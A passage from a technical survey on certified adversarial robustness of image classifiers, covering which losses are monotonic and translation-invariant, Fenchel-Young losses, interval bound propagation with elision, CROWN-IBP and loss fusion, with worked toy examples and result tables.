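The probability p_y falls when any difference rises, so any loss that never rises with p_y has both properties. Two such losses are 1 − p_y and the focal loss, −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y with γ ≥ 0, which gives less weight to examples that the network already classifies confidently. The focal loss never rises with p_y because its two factors, (1 − p_y)^γ and −ln p_y, are non-negative and never rise with p_y.

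Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions*, arranged several of these losses into a family with one parameter, τ ≥ 0. Let S = Σ e^(d_k), summed over the incorrect classes. The loss is ln(1 + S) if τ = 1, and otherwise

((1 + S)^(1 − τ) − 1)/(1 − τ).

Its derivative with respect to S is (1 + S)^(−τ), which is always positive, so every member of the family has both properties. The members still respond very differently to loose limits, as the toy network shows:

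| τ | Loss | Unaltered image | True worst case | Bounded loss with intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Sum of exponentials, S | 0.273 | 0.974 | 2.017 |
| 1 | Cross-entropy, −ln p_y | 0.241 | 0.680 | 1.104 |
| 1.5 | Generalized cross-entropy, 2(1 − √p_y) | 0.227 | 0.577 | 0.848 |
| 2 | 1 − p_y | 0.214 | 0.494 | 0.669 |

As the largest limit U_k grows, the bounded loss grows exponentially for τ = 0 and roughly linearly for cross-entropy, but for τ = 2 it never exceeds 1.

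The zero-one loss also has both properties, though it has no useful derivative. Raising an incorrect class's score can't make a wrong prediction right. This holds even with an arbitrary rule for ties, such as picking the tied class with the highest index, as Mao and colleagues do. The bounded zero-one loss is 0 exactly when the limits prove the prediction safe, so its average over a test set is the proved upper bound on the error.

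Multiplying a loss by a positive weight preserves both properties, as does adding losses that have them, taking their maximum, or applying a non-decreasing function to the result. Multiplying all the scores by a positive temperature also preserves both properties, because the larger of any two values of a score difference is still larger after scaling.

### Losses that fail

Softmax is translation-invariant, so any loss computed from the softmax probabilities is too, but it may not be monotonic. The squared error on probabilities, also called the Brier score, is (1 − p_y)² plus the sum of p_k² over the incorrect classes. Suppose the first of three classes is correct. With scores of (0, 10, 0), the network puts almost all the probability on one wrong class, and the loss is about 1 + 1 = 2.0. With scores of (0, 10, 10), it splits the probability between two wrong classes, and the loss is about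 1 + 0.25 + 0.25 = 1.5. Raising the third score, which belongs to an incorrect class, lowers the loss, so the loss is not monotonic. This can't happen with two classes, because the loss is then 2(1 − p_y)².

The absolute error on probabilities does not have this problem. It is 1 − p_y for the correct class plus the probabilities of the incorrect classes, which also sum to 1 − p_y, so the total is 2(1 − p_y). Mao and colleagues therefore list 1 − p_y as "mean absolute error". Bertsimas and colleagues list the absolute error among the losses that do not satisfy their assumptions, which is consistent with this if they mean the error on raw scores.

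Label smoothing, a common technique against overconfidence, fails for another reason. It replaces the label "certainly a cat" with a list of target probabilities q, such as 0.9 for cat and 0.05 each for dog and ship. Training on the output probabilities of a teacher network, as in distillation, uses soft labels of the same form. The cross-entropy becomes

−Σ q_k ln p_k = ln(1 + Σ e^(d_k)) − Σ q_k d_k,

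where the first sum is over all classes and the other two are over the incorrect ones. Its partial derivatives are p_k − q_k. They sum to zero, so the loss is translation-invariant, but the derivative for an incorrect class is negative whenever the network gives that class less than its target. For the toy image, the derivative for ship is 0.039 − 0.05 = −0.011, so a slightly higher ship score would lower the loss.

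The effect can be much larger for a confident network. Suppose both differences can be anywhere from −20 to −3 within the perturbation set. The smoothed loss is 0.395 when both are −3 and 2.0 when both are −20, because the smoothed targets penalize very confident predictions. Substituting the upper limits into the loss would therefore give 0.395, which is not a valid upper bound.

Attacks don't require an upper bound on the loss, so they can use losses that are unsuitable for bounds, and often do. The difference-of-logits-ratio loss, which AutoAttack uses, divides the largest d_k by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. This division keeps the loss unchanged when all the scores are rescaled. If the first class is correct, scores of (3, 2, 0) give −1/3 and scores of (3, 2, 1) give −1/2, so raising the lowest score lowers the loss.

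Some classifiers apply a sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), to each score separately and treat every class as its own yes-or-no question. Their loss is

ln(1 + e^(−z_y)) + Σ ln(1 + e^(z_k)).

It is monotonic because its derivative with respect to each incorrect class's score is a sigmoid, which is always positive. But it is not translation-invariant, since adding 10 to every score of the toy image raises the loss from 1.41 to 19.5.

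Squared error on raw scores has neither property. For the toy image, with a target of 1 for cat and 0 for the others, half the squared error is 0.5 × (1 + 0.25 + 1) = 1.125. Raising the ship score from −1 to 0 brings it closer to its target and lowers the loss to 0.625. Subtracting 0.5 from every score changes the loss to 1.25.

| Loss | Formula | Translation-invariant | Monotonic |
|---|---|---|---|
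| Cross-entropy | −ln p_y | Yes | Yes |
| Zero-one | 1 if the prediction is wrong, else 0 | Yes | Yes |
| Weston-Watkins hinge | Σ max(0, 1 + d_k) | Yes | Yes |
| Crammer-Singer hinge | max(0, 1 + largest d_k) | Yes | Yes |
| Focal | −(1 − p_y)^γ ln p_y | Yes | Yes |
| Absolute error on probabilities | 2(1 − p_y) | Yes | Yes |
| Squared error on probabilities | (1 − p_y)² + Σ p_k² | Yes | No |
| Cross-entropy with soft labels | −Σ q_k ln p_k, over all classes | Yes | No |
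| Difference-of-logits ratio | largest d_k ÷ (highest − third-highest score) | Yes | No |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge, centred scores | Σ max(0, z_k − average + 1/(K − 1)) | Yes | No |
| Lee-Lin-Wahba hinge, no constraint | Σ max(0, z_k + 1/(K − 1)) | No | Yes |
| One sigmoid per class | ln(1 + e^(−z_y)) + Σ ln(1 + e^(z_k)) | No | Yes |
| Squared error on raw scores | ½(z_y − 1)² + ½ Σ z_k² | No | No |

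### Fenchel-Young losses

Several of these verdicts follow from a single construction. Blondel, Martins and Niculae (2019), in *Learning with Fenchel-Young Losses*, start from a rule that turns scores into a prediction. The rule picks the list p that maximizes

Σ p_k z_k − Ω(p).

The first term rewards lists that put weight on high-scoring classes. The second, the regularizer Ω, usually makes confident predictions more costly. The corresponding Fenchel-Young loss is

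L(z, y) = max over p of [Σ p_k z_k − Ω(p)] + Ω(e_y) − z_y,

where e_y is the list with a 1 for the correct class and zeros elsewhere. If Ω is strictly convex, the gradient of the loss is the prediction minus the label.

The important choice for the bound is which lists p the maximization allows. Suppose it allows only probability vectors, whose entries are non-negative and sum to one. These vectors form the probability simplex. Because the entries sum to one, z_y can move inside the maximum, and the loss becomes

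L(z, y) = max over p of [Σ p_k d_k − Ω(p)] + Ω(e_y).

The loss depends only on differences, so it is translation-invariant. Because no p_k is negative, raising a difference never lowers the expression in brackets, for any p. The maximum over p therefore doesn't fall either, so the loss is monotonic. This argument does not require Ω to be convex or the loss to be differentiable, and it still holds if Ω depends on the label.

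If the regularizer is the negative Shannon entropy, Σ p_k ln p_k, the prediction rule is softmax and the loss is cross-entropy. Ω(p) = p_y − 1 gives the Crammer-Singer hinge loss. Half the sum of the squared probabilities gives the sparsemax loss, whose prediction rule can assign low-scoring classes a probability of exactly zero. For the toy image, the sparsemax loss is 0, its true worst case is 0.063, and the limits from the linear program give an upper bound of 0.141 on that worst case.

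Some losses lack one or both properties because p has a different domain. If each p_k can be anywhere between 0 and 1, a suitable entropy gives one sigmoid per class. The loss is still monotonic because the entries are non-negative, but it is not translation-invariant because they need not sum to one. If p can be any list of numbers, half its squared length gives the squared error on raw scores, which has neither property. With soft labels, p is still a probability vector, but subtracting a label with several positive entries can make the gradient negative for an incorrect class, which breaks monotonicity.

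Wang and Scott restrict the term "Fenchel-Young loss" to the simplex, so their statement that these losses depend only on margins does not contradict the sigmoid example in Blondel and colleagues. Some losses with both properties are not Fenchel-Young losses. The zero-one loss and 1 − p_y are examples, since neither is convex in the scores and all Fenchel-Young losses are.

### Bounds when a property fails

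A loss that fails a test can still have a computable upper bound, but usually a looser one, or one that needs more limits.

The sigmoid loss is not translation-invariant, so limits on the score differences are not enough to bound it. In the toy network, substituting the true maximum differences, with 0 for the correct class, gives 1.480, but the loss reaches 2.142 at the image (0.7, 0.5). Limits on the scores themselves work, because this loss never increases when the correct score rises and never decreases when an incorrect score rises. Evaluating it at the lower limit for cat and the upper limits for dog and ship gives a valid upper bound of 2.708. When a loss is not translation-invariant, its behaviour in the correct score no longer follows from monotonicity and needs a separate check.

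The centred Lee-Lin-Wahba loss needs upper bounds on different quantities, the centred scores (each z_k minus the average score), because it never falls when one of them rises. Each centred score is a linear function of the scores, like a score difference, and Wong and Kolter's backward pass can bound any such function. In the toy network, the centred dog and ship scores are at most 0.667 and −0.5, which gives a bound of 1.167 on the loss. The bound is exact in this case.

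For the squared error on probabilities, one option is to bound a larger loss that has both properties. The squared probabilities of the incorrect classes sum to at most (1 − p_y)², so the squared error is at most 2(1 − p_y)², which decreases as p_y increases. This larger loss is never more than twice the squared error.

A tighter option is available if the limits U_k are all zero or negative. The derivative of the squared error with respect to an incorrect score is

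2p_k(p_k + p_y − the sum of all squared probabilities).

When the correct class has the highest probability, the sum of the squares is at most p_y, so the derivative can't be negative and the loss is monotonic. The limits can then be substituted directly into the formula. With the linear program's limits for the toy network, this gives 0.446, compared with 0.571 for the larger loss and a true worst case of 0.373.

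With soft labels, bounding the loss requires both upper and lower limits on the differences d_k. In the formula for the smoothed loss, ln(1 + Σ e^(d_k)) is largest at the upper limits, and −Σ q_k d_k is largest at the lower limits. Bounding the two terms separately gives a valid upper bound on the loss, although there may be no single input that produces both extremes.

Another method uses an identity from Blondel and colleagues, in which the loss for a soft label is a weighted average of the losses for ordinary labels, plus a constant that doesn't depend on the scores. The smoothed cross-entropy is 0.9 times the cross-entropy for cat, plus 0.05 times the cross-entropy for dog and 0.05 times the cross-entropy for ship. Each of these three cross-entropies has both properties with respect to its own label, so the 2018 theorem bounds each one separately. This requires a limit on the score difference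 for every ordered pair of classes, so there are K(K − 1) limits instead of 2(K − 1), or 90 instead of 18 for ten classes.

When both methods use the true maxima, the average is never looser than the split, because the maximum of z_k − z_j is at most the sum of the maxima of z_k − z_y and z_y − z_j. In the toy network, the average gives 0.998 and the split gives 1.055, while the true worst case is 0.755.

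Even the squared error on raw scores is easy to bound. It is a sum of one term per score, and each term is largest at one end of that score's interval. In the toy network, taking the worse end for every class gives an upper bound of 0.5 × (4 + 2.25 + 4) = 5.125, while the true worst case is 4.125.

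## Tightening the bound, 2018 to 2020: the last layer and the sum over classes

A bounded loss can exceed the worst-case loss because the upper bounds on the score differences are too high, or because the loss combines maxima that no single input reaches at once. Work published between 2018 and 2020 reduced both sources of excess while keeping the amount of computation practical for training.

### Worst-case scores

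Gowal and colleagues computed the cross-entropy of worst-case scores, setting the correct class's score to the lower limit of its interval and every other class's score to its upper limit.

This gives a valid bound because neither raising an incorrect score nor lowering the correct one can reduce a loss with both properties.

In terms of differences, the method sets

U_k = (upper limit of z_k) − (lower limit of z_y).

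Suppose the last hidden layer of a network has two outputs, or features, with h₁ between 1 and 3 and h₂ between −1 and 1. Every combination of the two is possible. (Since h₂ can be negative, the activation function is not a ReLU. It could be a leaky ReLU, which shrinks negative numbers instead of replacing them with zero.) The last layer computes three scores, one for the correct class y and two for the incorrect classes a and b:

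z_y = 2h₁ + 1, z_a = h₁ + h₂ and z_b = h₁ − h₂.

The correct score lies between 2 × 1 + 1 = 3 and 2 × 3 + 1 = 7. Each incorrect score lies between 1 − 1 = 0 and 3 + 1 = 4. The worst-case scores are therefore 3 for y and 4 for both a and b, so both differences have a limit of 4 − 3 = 1. The cross-entropy bound is

ln(1 + e¹ + e¹) = ln(6.437) = 1.862.

Both limits are positive, so this method can't certify the image.

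### Eliding the last layer

The bound is far too high even though all six score limits are exact. The correct score is 3 only when h₁ = 1, and the incorrect scores reach 4 only when h₁ = 3, so these scores cannot occur together. All three scores rise with h₁, but computing their intervals separately ignores this.

Gowal and colleagues recovered it by merging the last layer with the subtraction z_k − z_y, a step they called elision. Both operations are affine, so their combination is a single affine layer that computes the differences directly from the features. In the example,

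d_a = (h₁ + h₂) − (2h₁ + 1) = −h₁ + h₂ − 1,

d_b = (h₁ − h₂) − (2h₁ + 1) = −h₁ − h₂ − 1.

The difference d_a is highest when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = 1, and d_b is highest when h₁ = 1 and h₂ = −1. Both maxima are −1. The bound falls to

ln(1 + e⁻¹ + e⁻¹) = ln(1.736) = 0.551,

and because both limits are negative, the image is now certified.

Let w_k be the last layer's weights for class k, and let feature j have an interval of radius r_j. Feature j adds r_j(|w_kj| + |w_yj|) to the limit on d_k with separate score limits, but only r_j|w_kj − w_yj| with elision. If the two weights have opposite signs, or either is zero, these amounts are equal. If they have the same sign, elision lowers the limit by 2r_j times the smaller of their absolute values. In the example, h₁ has radius 1 and weights of 1 and 2, so elision lowers the limit by 2 × 1 × 1 = 2, from 1 to −1. The other feature contributes no reduction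 because its weight for the correct class is zero.

Elision changes nothing in the cat network, because the cat score depends on h₁ with weight 1, the ship score with weight −1, and the dog score not at all. The network's cross-entropy bound with intervals stays at 1.104.

Translation invariance makes elision possible. After the merger, the network outputs only differences between scores, so a loss that needs the scores themselves, such as the loss with one sigmoid per class, cannot be computed. Elision also makes the bound translation-invariant, as the loss already was. If we add 10h₁ to all three scores in the example, the differences and the loss stay the same for every input, and so does the elided bound of 0.551. But the correct score now ranges from 13 to 37 and the incorrect ones from 10 to 34, so the separate limits give differences of up to 21 and a cross-entropy bound of 21.7.

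Elision removes only the looseness in the last layer. The bounds on the features still come from interval arithmetic, which ignores how the features depend on each other through earlier layers. Because the step adds so little computation, it became part of the standard method. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* includes it in its description of IBP, and Kaulen and colleagues define the purpose of IBP as bounding the score differences, with the opposite sign convention.

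### Training with intervals

Gowal and colleagues trained on a weighted sum of two cross-entropies, one for the original image and one for the worst case:

κ L(z, y) + (1 − κ) L(ẑ, y),

where ẑ is the list of worst-case scores. The weight κ starts at 1, so that the network first learns to classify unaltered images, and falls gradually to 0.5 or 0. The radius ε starts at zero and grows to its target over thousands of training steps. In large networks, intervals can become extremely wide from one layer to the next, and a full-sized radius at the start makes the bound useless as a guide. In their tests on MNIST at ε = 0.4, networks without this gradual increase failed to train and reached an accuracy of 11.35% at best.

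They also measured how much the choice of loss and the use of elision contributed. They trained ten networks per setting for each of three network sizes, on MNIST at ε = 0.4. The alternative to cross-entropy was a softplus, ln(1 + e^a), applied to each score difference separately. This smooth version of the hinge loss is both monotonic and translation-invariant. The median proved errors from interval limits alone were as follows.

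| Training loss | Elision in training | Small network | Medium network | Large network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softplus | No | 30.09% | 20.24% | 18.32% |
| Softplus | Yes | 26.21% | 19.96% | 18.03% |
| Cross-entropy | No | 25.67% | 18.10% | 16.39% |
| Cross-entropy | Yes | 24.94% | 18.02% | 16.33% |

Changing the loss reduced the error more than adding elision did. Without elision, switching from softplus to cross-entropy reduced the error by 4.42 percentage points in the small network and by about 2 points in the other two. Elision reduced the small network's error by 3.88 points with softplus, but by only 0.73 points with cross-entropy. In the medium and large networks with cross-entropy, it reduced the error by less than 0.1 points. Gowal and colleagues saw this as evidence that networks with more capacity can adapt to a looser bound. All the errors in the table were measured with elision,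 so the comparison shows only its effect on training.

The smaller differences are well within the variation between runs. For the small network with cross-entropy, the middle half of the runs had errors between 24.04% and 26.71% without elision and between 23.10% and 26.63% with it. Gowal and colleagues wrote that elision tends to make results more consistent, but this is true of the medium network and not the small one.

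The ablation in their appendix covers one dataset at one radius and has no results for the hinge loss. Yet they say in the main text that it shows cross-entropy beating both a hinge loss and a softplus "across all datasets and model sizes", which is more than the experiment supports.

Cross-entropy may have the advantage because the two losses distribute their gradients over the classes differently. The derivative of cross-entropy with respect to each limit U_k is a softmax probability, and the probabilities of the incorrect classes sum to less than one, so the classes with the highest limits receive most of the weight. With softplus, the derivative for each class is a separate sigmoid, which is close to 1 whenever that class's limit is large and positive. If intervals are wide and all nine incorrect digits have large positive limits, softplus weights them almost equally. The ablation did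 not test this explanation.

### Certified errors in 2018

The table below gives the main results. The solver column shows the proved error after Gowal and colleagues ran an exact solver, and the interval column shows the proved error from interval limits alone. For comparison, they trained networks with the dual bound of Wong and colleagues and checked them with the same solver.

| Dataset and radius | Clean error | Error under PGD | Proved error, solver | Proved error, intervals | Proved error, dual-bound training |
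|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.23% | 2.92% | 3.01% |
| MNIST, 0.2 | 1.66% | 3.90% | 4.48% | 4.53% | 7.27% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.05% | 8.21% | 26.92% |
| SVHN, 0.01 | 14.82% | 32.46% | 37.60% | 39.35% | 37.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 49.98% | 55.88% | 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 67.96% | 68.44% | 79.21% |

For most of these networks, interval arithmetic alone proved nearly as much as the exact solver. This was surprising because Wong and Kolter had found such bounds very loose on a random network. Training had changed the networks in a way that made the bounds tighter. Gowal and colleagues also showed this on a network with two inputs and three hidden layers of 100 units, where the interval box was at first much larger than the true set of outputs but shrank towards it during training.

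Lyu, Guo and colleagues (2021) found in *Towards Evaluating and Training Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* that most ReLUs in networks trained with IBP were dead, meaning that their inputs stayed at or below zero throughout the perturbation set. In a normally trained network, more than 95% of the ReLUs were unstable. Dead ReLUs are a likely explanation for how IBP training limits interval growth, because they output zero whatever the perturbation. They also carry no information about the image and pass no gradient back, which Lyu and colleagues thought could limit what the network learns.

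IBP's advantage over the dual bound grew with the radius. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the two methods performed equally well in this comparison, and Wong and colleagues had themselves reported a lower error of 46.11%. Network size explains part of the difference elsewhere, because Gowal and colleagues could not train their largest network with the dual bound. But they reported that IBP also had lower errors at equal network sizes, except at 2/255 on CIFAR-10.

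IBP's speed made it possible to train the larger networks. For the small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 1.5 seconds with ordinary training, 3.5 seconds with IBP, 8.5 seconds with adversarial training and two minutes with the faster version of the dual bound. IBP also gave the first non-trivial certificates on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Gowal and colleagues shrank the photographs to 64 by 64 pixels. At ε = 1/255, the proved error was 93.87%, compared with 99.9% for guessing.

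### CROWN-IBP and the disputed CIFAR-10 figure

Other researchers struggled to reproduce the CIFAR-10 result at 8/255. After corresponding with Gowal and colleagues, Zhang, Chen and colleagues reported in *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks* (2019) that the proved error of 68.44% with intervals required an additional loss on adversarial examples, which is missing from the published formula. Without this loss, the proved error was 73.52% with intervals and 72.91% with a solver.

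Computing resources also affected the result. Gowal and colleagues had used 32 cores of Google's tensor processing units, which are machine-learning chips, and made 3,200 passes over the training data in batches of 1,600 images. With 350 passes and batches of 50, they reached 71.70%. Later comparisons used 70.81% as the IBP baseline. These figures for nominally the same method span about five points, so small differences between losses or bounds on CIFAR-10 are hard to interpret unless the rest of the training was the same.

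Zhang and colleagues attributed part of the difficulty to the start of training, when the weights have not yet adapted and interval limits are very loose. Their method, CROWN-IBP, uses intervals for the hidden layers and then bounds the score differences with a backward pass from CROWN, an earlier verification method similar to Wong and Kolter's. Because the intervals already bound the hidden units, CROWN-IBP avoids the most computationally intensive part of Wong and Kolter's method, which is bounding every hidden unit separately.

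The training limits are a weighted average of the two kinds:

U_k = (1 − β) × (interval limit) + β × (backward limit).

A weighted average of two valid upper limits is also valid, so the theorem applies for any β between 0 and 1. In the cat network, the interval limit for dog is 0.5. The backward limit is −0.25, as with the linear program, because intervals are exact for the first layer. At β = 0.5, the combined limit is 0.125. Zhang and colleagues lowered β from 1 to 0 during training, so training ended on intervals alone. Looser bounds often train better networks, and later research on this is part of the work on methods that mix bounds and attacks.

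Lyu and colleagues collected results for the same network architecture under both methods:

| Dataset and radius | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, CROWN-IBP | Proved error, IBP | Proved error, CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 39.22% | 28.48% | 55.19% | 46.03% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 58.43% | 54.02% | 70.81% | 66.94% |
| MNIST, 0.4 | 2.74% | 2.17% | 14.80% | 12.06% |

All the verified errors in this table were computed with interval bounds, so the improvement comes from the networks themselves rather than from a tighter verification method.

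A backward pass can even give looser bounds than interval arithmetic. For an unstable ReLU with input a, CROWN bounds the output h from below with either h ≥ 0 or h ≥ a. By default it uses h ≥ a when the input's interval extends further above zero than below it. But h ≥ a allows negative outputs, which interval arithmetic rules out. Lyu and colleagues proved that CROWN-IBP is never looser than IBP if the lower line is never below the interval limit. On a CIFAR-10 network trained with IBP, the proved error was 70.10% with intervals, 85.66% with CROWN-IBP's default lines, and 70.01% with lines that meet this condition. The improvement over intervals is tiny because most of the ReLUs are dead, which both methods treat exactly.

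### The gap that exact differences leave

Tighter limits can't remove all of the excess. In the example with features h₁ and h₂, the limits of −1 on both differences are exact, so no method can lower them. But no single input reaches both limits, because d_a is −1 only at h₂ = 1, where d_b is −3, and d_b is −1 only at h₂ = −1, where d_a is −3.

The sum e^(d_a) + e^(d_b) is a convex function of the features, so its maximum over the box is at a corner. At the two corners with h₁ = 1, the sum is e⁻¹ + e⁻³ = 0.418. At the two corners with h₁ = 3, it is e⁻³ + e⁻⁵ = 0.057. The true worst-case cross-entropy is therefore ln(1.418) = 0.349, compared with the bound of 0.551.

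The maximum size of this gap depends on the number of classes and the loss. From here on, we assume that each limit is the exact maximum m_k and that some allowed input attains it. The second assumption holds for any continuous network on an ℓ∞ ball that includes its boundary.

With two classes, there is no gap. There is only one incorrect class, so some allowed input has d = m, and the loss at that input equals the bounded loss.

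**There is no gap for a loss that depends only on the largest difference.** Such a loss has the form φ(max_k d_k), where φ is nondecreasing. Let M be the largest of the maxima m_k, so the bounded loss is φ(M). At some input in the set, one difference equals M. No difference exceeds M anywhere in the set, so the true loss at that input is also φ(M). This argument covers the Crammer-Singer hinge loss, and the zero-one loss if ties count as errors. Computing each m_k exactly therefore certifies every truly robust image, and the gap between classes affects only the training loss.

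**For cross-entropy with K ≥ 3 classes, the gap is less than ln(K − 1).** At the input where one difference reaches M, the other incorrect classes still add positive terms to the sum, so

worst-case loss > ln(1 + e^M).

None of the K − 1 maxima exceeds M, so

bounded loss ≤ ln(1 + (K − 1)e^M).

The gap is therefore less than the logarithm of the ratio

(1 + (K − 1)e^M)/(1 + e^M).

When K > 2, this ratio is less than K − 1, because multiplying the denominator by K − 1 gives (K − 1) + (K − 1)e^M, which is greater than the numerator.

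For the three classes in the example, the ceiling is ln 2 = 0.693 and the actual gap is 0.202. The ceiling rises to 2.197 for ten classes and 6.907 for 1,000. The gap comes close to its ceiling only if M is large and each class peaks at an input where the others are far below it. When the correct class leads by a wide margin, the gap is much smaller. With ten classes and M = −5, the ratio above limits it to about 0.05.

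For the Weston-Watkins hinge loss, the gap has no such constant ceiling. If two incorrect classes can each lead the correct class by M, but only at inputs where the other trails the correct class by more than 1, the worst-case loss is M + 1 and the bounded loss is 2M + 2. The gap is therefore M + 1, which grows without limit as M does.

In *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, Khim and Loh (2019) studied how well robustness carries over from training data to new data. They moved the maximization from the loss to the classifier's output. For two classes and a monotonic loss, they proved that evaluating the loss at the worst output gives exactly the worst-case loss. For several classes, they replaced each score with its own worst value and proved only an inequality, noting that "we do not have exact equality" in that setting.

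Their multi-class loss was a truncated hinge loss on the correct class's lead over its closest rival. It depends only on the largest score difference, so by the previous argument, exact bounds on the differences would have restored equality. The looseness comes from bounding each score separately, as Gowal and colleagues' method does without elision. For a linear classifier with weight vector θ_k for class k and correct class y, separate bounds add ε(‖θ_k‖₁ + ‖θ_y‖₁) to a score difference within an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, where ‖·‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values. The exact amount is ε‖θ_k − θ_y‖₁, which elision gives when the last layer is the whole network.

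### Loss fusion

Cross-entropy does not depend only on the largest difference, so reducing its gap requires a bound on the classes together. Xu, Shi and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond*, treated the loss as the last part of the network and bounded it directly, a technique they called loss fusion. They wrote cross-entropy as ln S, where

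S = 1 + Σ e^(d_k),

and computed an upper bound on S. Since the logarithm always rises, the logarithm of that bound is an upper bound on the loss.

The exponentials need a relaxation. Suppose a difference d lies between l and U. The exponential curve is convex, so between those two points it lies below its chord, the straight line that joins them:

e^d ≤ e^U + s(d − U), where s = (e^U − e^l)/(U − l).

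In the example, both differences lie between −5 and −1. The chord's slope is

s = (e⁻¹ − e⁻⁵)/4 = (0.3679 − 0.0067)/4 = 0.0903,

so each exponential is at most 0.3679 + 0.0903(d + 1). Adding the two chords gives

e^(d_a) + e^(d_b) ≤ 0.7358 + 0.0903(d_a + d_b + 2).

The next step is to write the differences in terms of the features. Because d_a + d_b = −2h₁ − 2, the feature h₂ cancels and the right-hand side becomes

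0.7358 − 0.1806h₁.

It is highest at h₁ = 1, where it equals 0.5552. The bound on the loss is ln(1.5552) = 0.442, down from 0.551.

The ordinary bounded loss corresponds to a cruder relaxation that replaces e^d with the constant e^U. This loses the information that one difference must be low when the other is high. The chord keeps some of that information because it is a function of d, but it is still not exact. At h₁ = h₂ = 1, where d_b = −3, the chord gives 0.187 and the true exponential is 0.050. This gap accounts for the whole remaining distance to the true worst case of 0.349.

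In a full network, the chord slopes become the starting coefficients of a backward pass through the hidden layers to the pixels. The slopes are positive because the exponential rises, so the pass needs only upper bounds on the differences. But constructing the chords requires a lower limit l as well as an upper limit U for each difference, and the 2018 theorem did not require the lower limit.

We can also put the fused bound on S directly into the formulas for the losses in Mao, Mohri and Zhong's family, including 1 − p_y, because they are all increasing functions of S.

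### The theorem and its conditions

Xu and colleagues proved that, if both methods use the same limits on the differences and the same relaxation of the hidden layers,

worst-case loss ≤ ln S̄ ≤ bounded loss,

where S̄ is the upper bound on S. The first inequality holds because S̄ is never below S. The second holds because the chord never rises above the constant e^U, and is strictly below it everywhere except at d = U when the interval has positive width.

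The theorem statement and the surrounding text mistakenly call the middle quantity a "lower bound" on S and mark it with a bar underneath, which could mislead anyone who implements the theorem. The proof in the appendix correctly calls it an upper bound. A lower bound on S would not bound the worst-case loss. In the example, S falls to 1.037 at h₁ = 3 and h₂ = 0, so any lower bound on S gives a loss of at most 0.036, far below the worst case of 0.349.

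The condition of equal limits may not hold in CROWN-IBP. Without fusion, the method computes the limits on the differences with a backward pass, but with fusion, it takes the chords' endpoints from intervals, which are usually looser. Xu and colleagues acknowledged that fusion may therefore not give the tighter bound in practice.

In the cat network, for example, intervals put d_dog between −3 and 0.5 and d_ship between −5 and −1, and the chords over these ranges have slopes of 0.457 and 0.090. The relaxed network reaches its maximum at the image (0.5, 0.5), where the relaxed differences are −0.25 and −1 and the chords give 1.306 and 0.368. The fused bound is therefore ln(1 + 1.306 + 0.368) = 0.984. CROWN-IBP without fusion puts −0.25 and −1 directly into the exponentials and gets 0.764.

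| Bound on the cross-entropy | Example with h₁ and h₂ | Cat network |
|---|---|---|
| Separate score limits | 1.862 | 1.104 |
| Interval limits on the differences | 0.551 | 1.104 |
| Backward limits on the differences | 0.551 | 0.764 |
| Loss fusion | 0.442 | 0.984 |
| True worst case | 0.349 | 0.680 |

### Cost and results of fusion

The more important benefit of fusion was speed. A backward pass carries one set of coefficients for each quantity it bounds, so bounding K score differences takes about K times as much work as one ordinary pass through the network, even if a program handles them together as a matrix. After fusion, the backward pass has to bound only S, so the work no longer grows with K. This matters much more for 200 or 1,000 classes than for ten.

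Xu and colleagues timed one pass over the training data on four consumer graphics cards. Tiny ImageNet is a reduced, 200-class version of ImageNet. The CNN is a seven-layer convolutional network, and ResNeXt is a larger network.

| Dataset and network | Ordinary training | IBP | Backward pass, no fusion | Backward pass with fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CNN | 11.9 s | 22.2 s | 56.1 s | 33.4 s |
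| CIFAR-10, ResNeXt | 14.8 s | 32.4 s | 132.7 s | 55.8 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, CNN | 56.7 s | 112.1 s | Out of memory | 163.3 s |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNeXt | 92.6 s | 191.3 s | Out of memory | 337.8 s |

Memory was often the tighter constraint. On CIFAR-10, the CNN needed 20.5 gigabytes without fusion and 10.3 with it. Two other large networks did not fit in memory without fusion, even with ten classes.

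Fusion made it possible to train these larger networks with tighter bounds than IBP's. Xu and colleagues used the fused bound only for training, so all the proved errors below were computed with IBP.

| Dataset, radius and network | Clean error, IBP | Clean error, fusion | Proved error, IBP | Proved error, fusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255, CNN | 57.95% | 53.71% | 69.56% | 66.62% |
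| CIFAR-10, 8/255, ResNeXt | 56.32% | 53.85% | 70.41% | 68.25% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, CNN | 78.54% | 78.42% | 87.96% | 87.31% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255, WideResNet | 73.54% | 72.18% | 85.15% | 84.14% |

On CIFAR-10, the CNN's proved error was about 3 points lower with fusion than with IBP, but only 0.32 points lower than the 66.94% that CROWN-IBP had reached without fusion on a different network. A difference this small is not evidence that the fused bound trains better networks. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, Xu and colleagues reached a proved error of 91.27% at ε = 1/255, compared with 93.87% for Gowal and colleagues.

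Even these experiments used the tighter, fused bound only early in training. Of the 2,000 passes over the CIFAR-10 data, the first 200 used unaltered images, and the next 800 increased the radius while shifting gradually from the fused bound to intervals. The rest, about half of the total, used intervals alone.

The CNN had a certified accuracy of 33.38% and a clean accuracy of 46.29%. If the test sets are comparable, De Palma's teacher-trained network from 2026 improved certified accuracy by only about 2 points, but clean accuracy by almost 9.

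## Bounds from robust optimization, 2021 to 2023

IBP and Wong and Kolter's dual bound both need limits on every hidden unit, and looseness in one layer carries over into the next. Bertsimas and colleagues instead tried to bound each score difference across the whole network at once. They used tools from robust optimization, a branch of operations research that looks for decisions that hold up under the worst case of uncertain data. Because they assumed a monotonic and translation-invariant loss, they needed only upper limits on these differences. Their first method, aRUB (approximate robust upper bound), only estimates these limits, while their second, RUB (robust upper bound), gives proven limits.

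### Linearizing the score differences

As long as no ReLU switches between active and inactive, each score difference changes at a constant rate:

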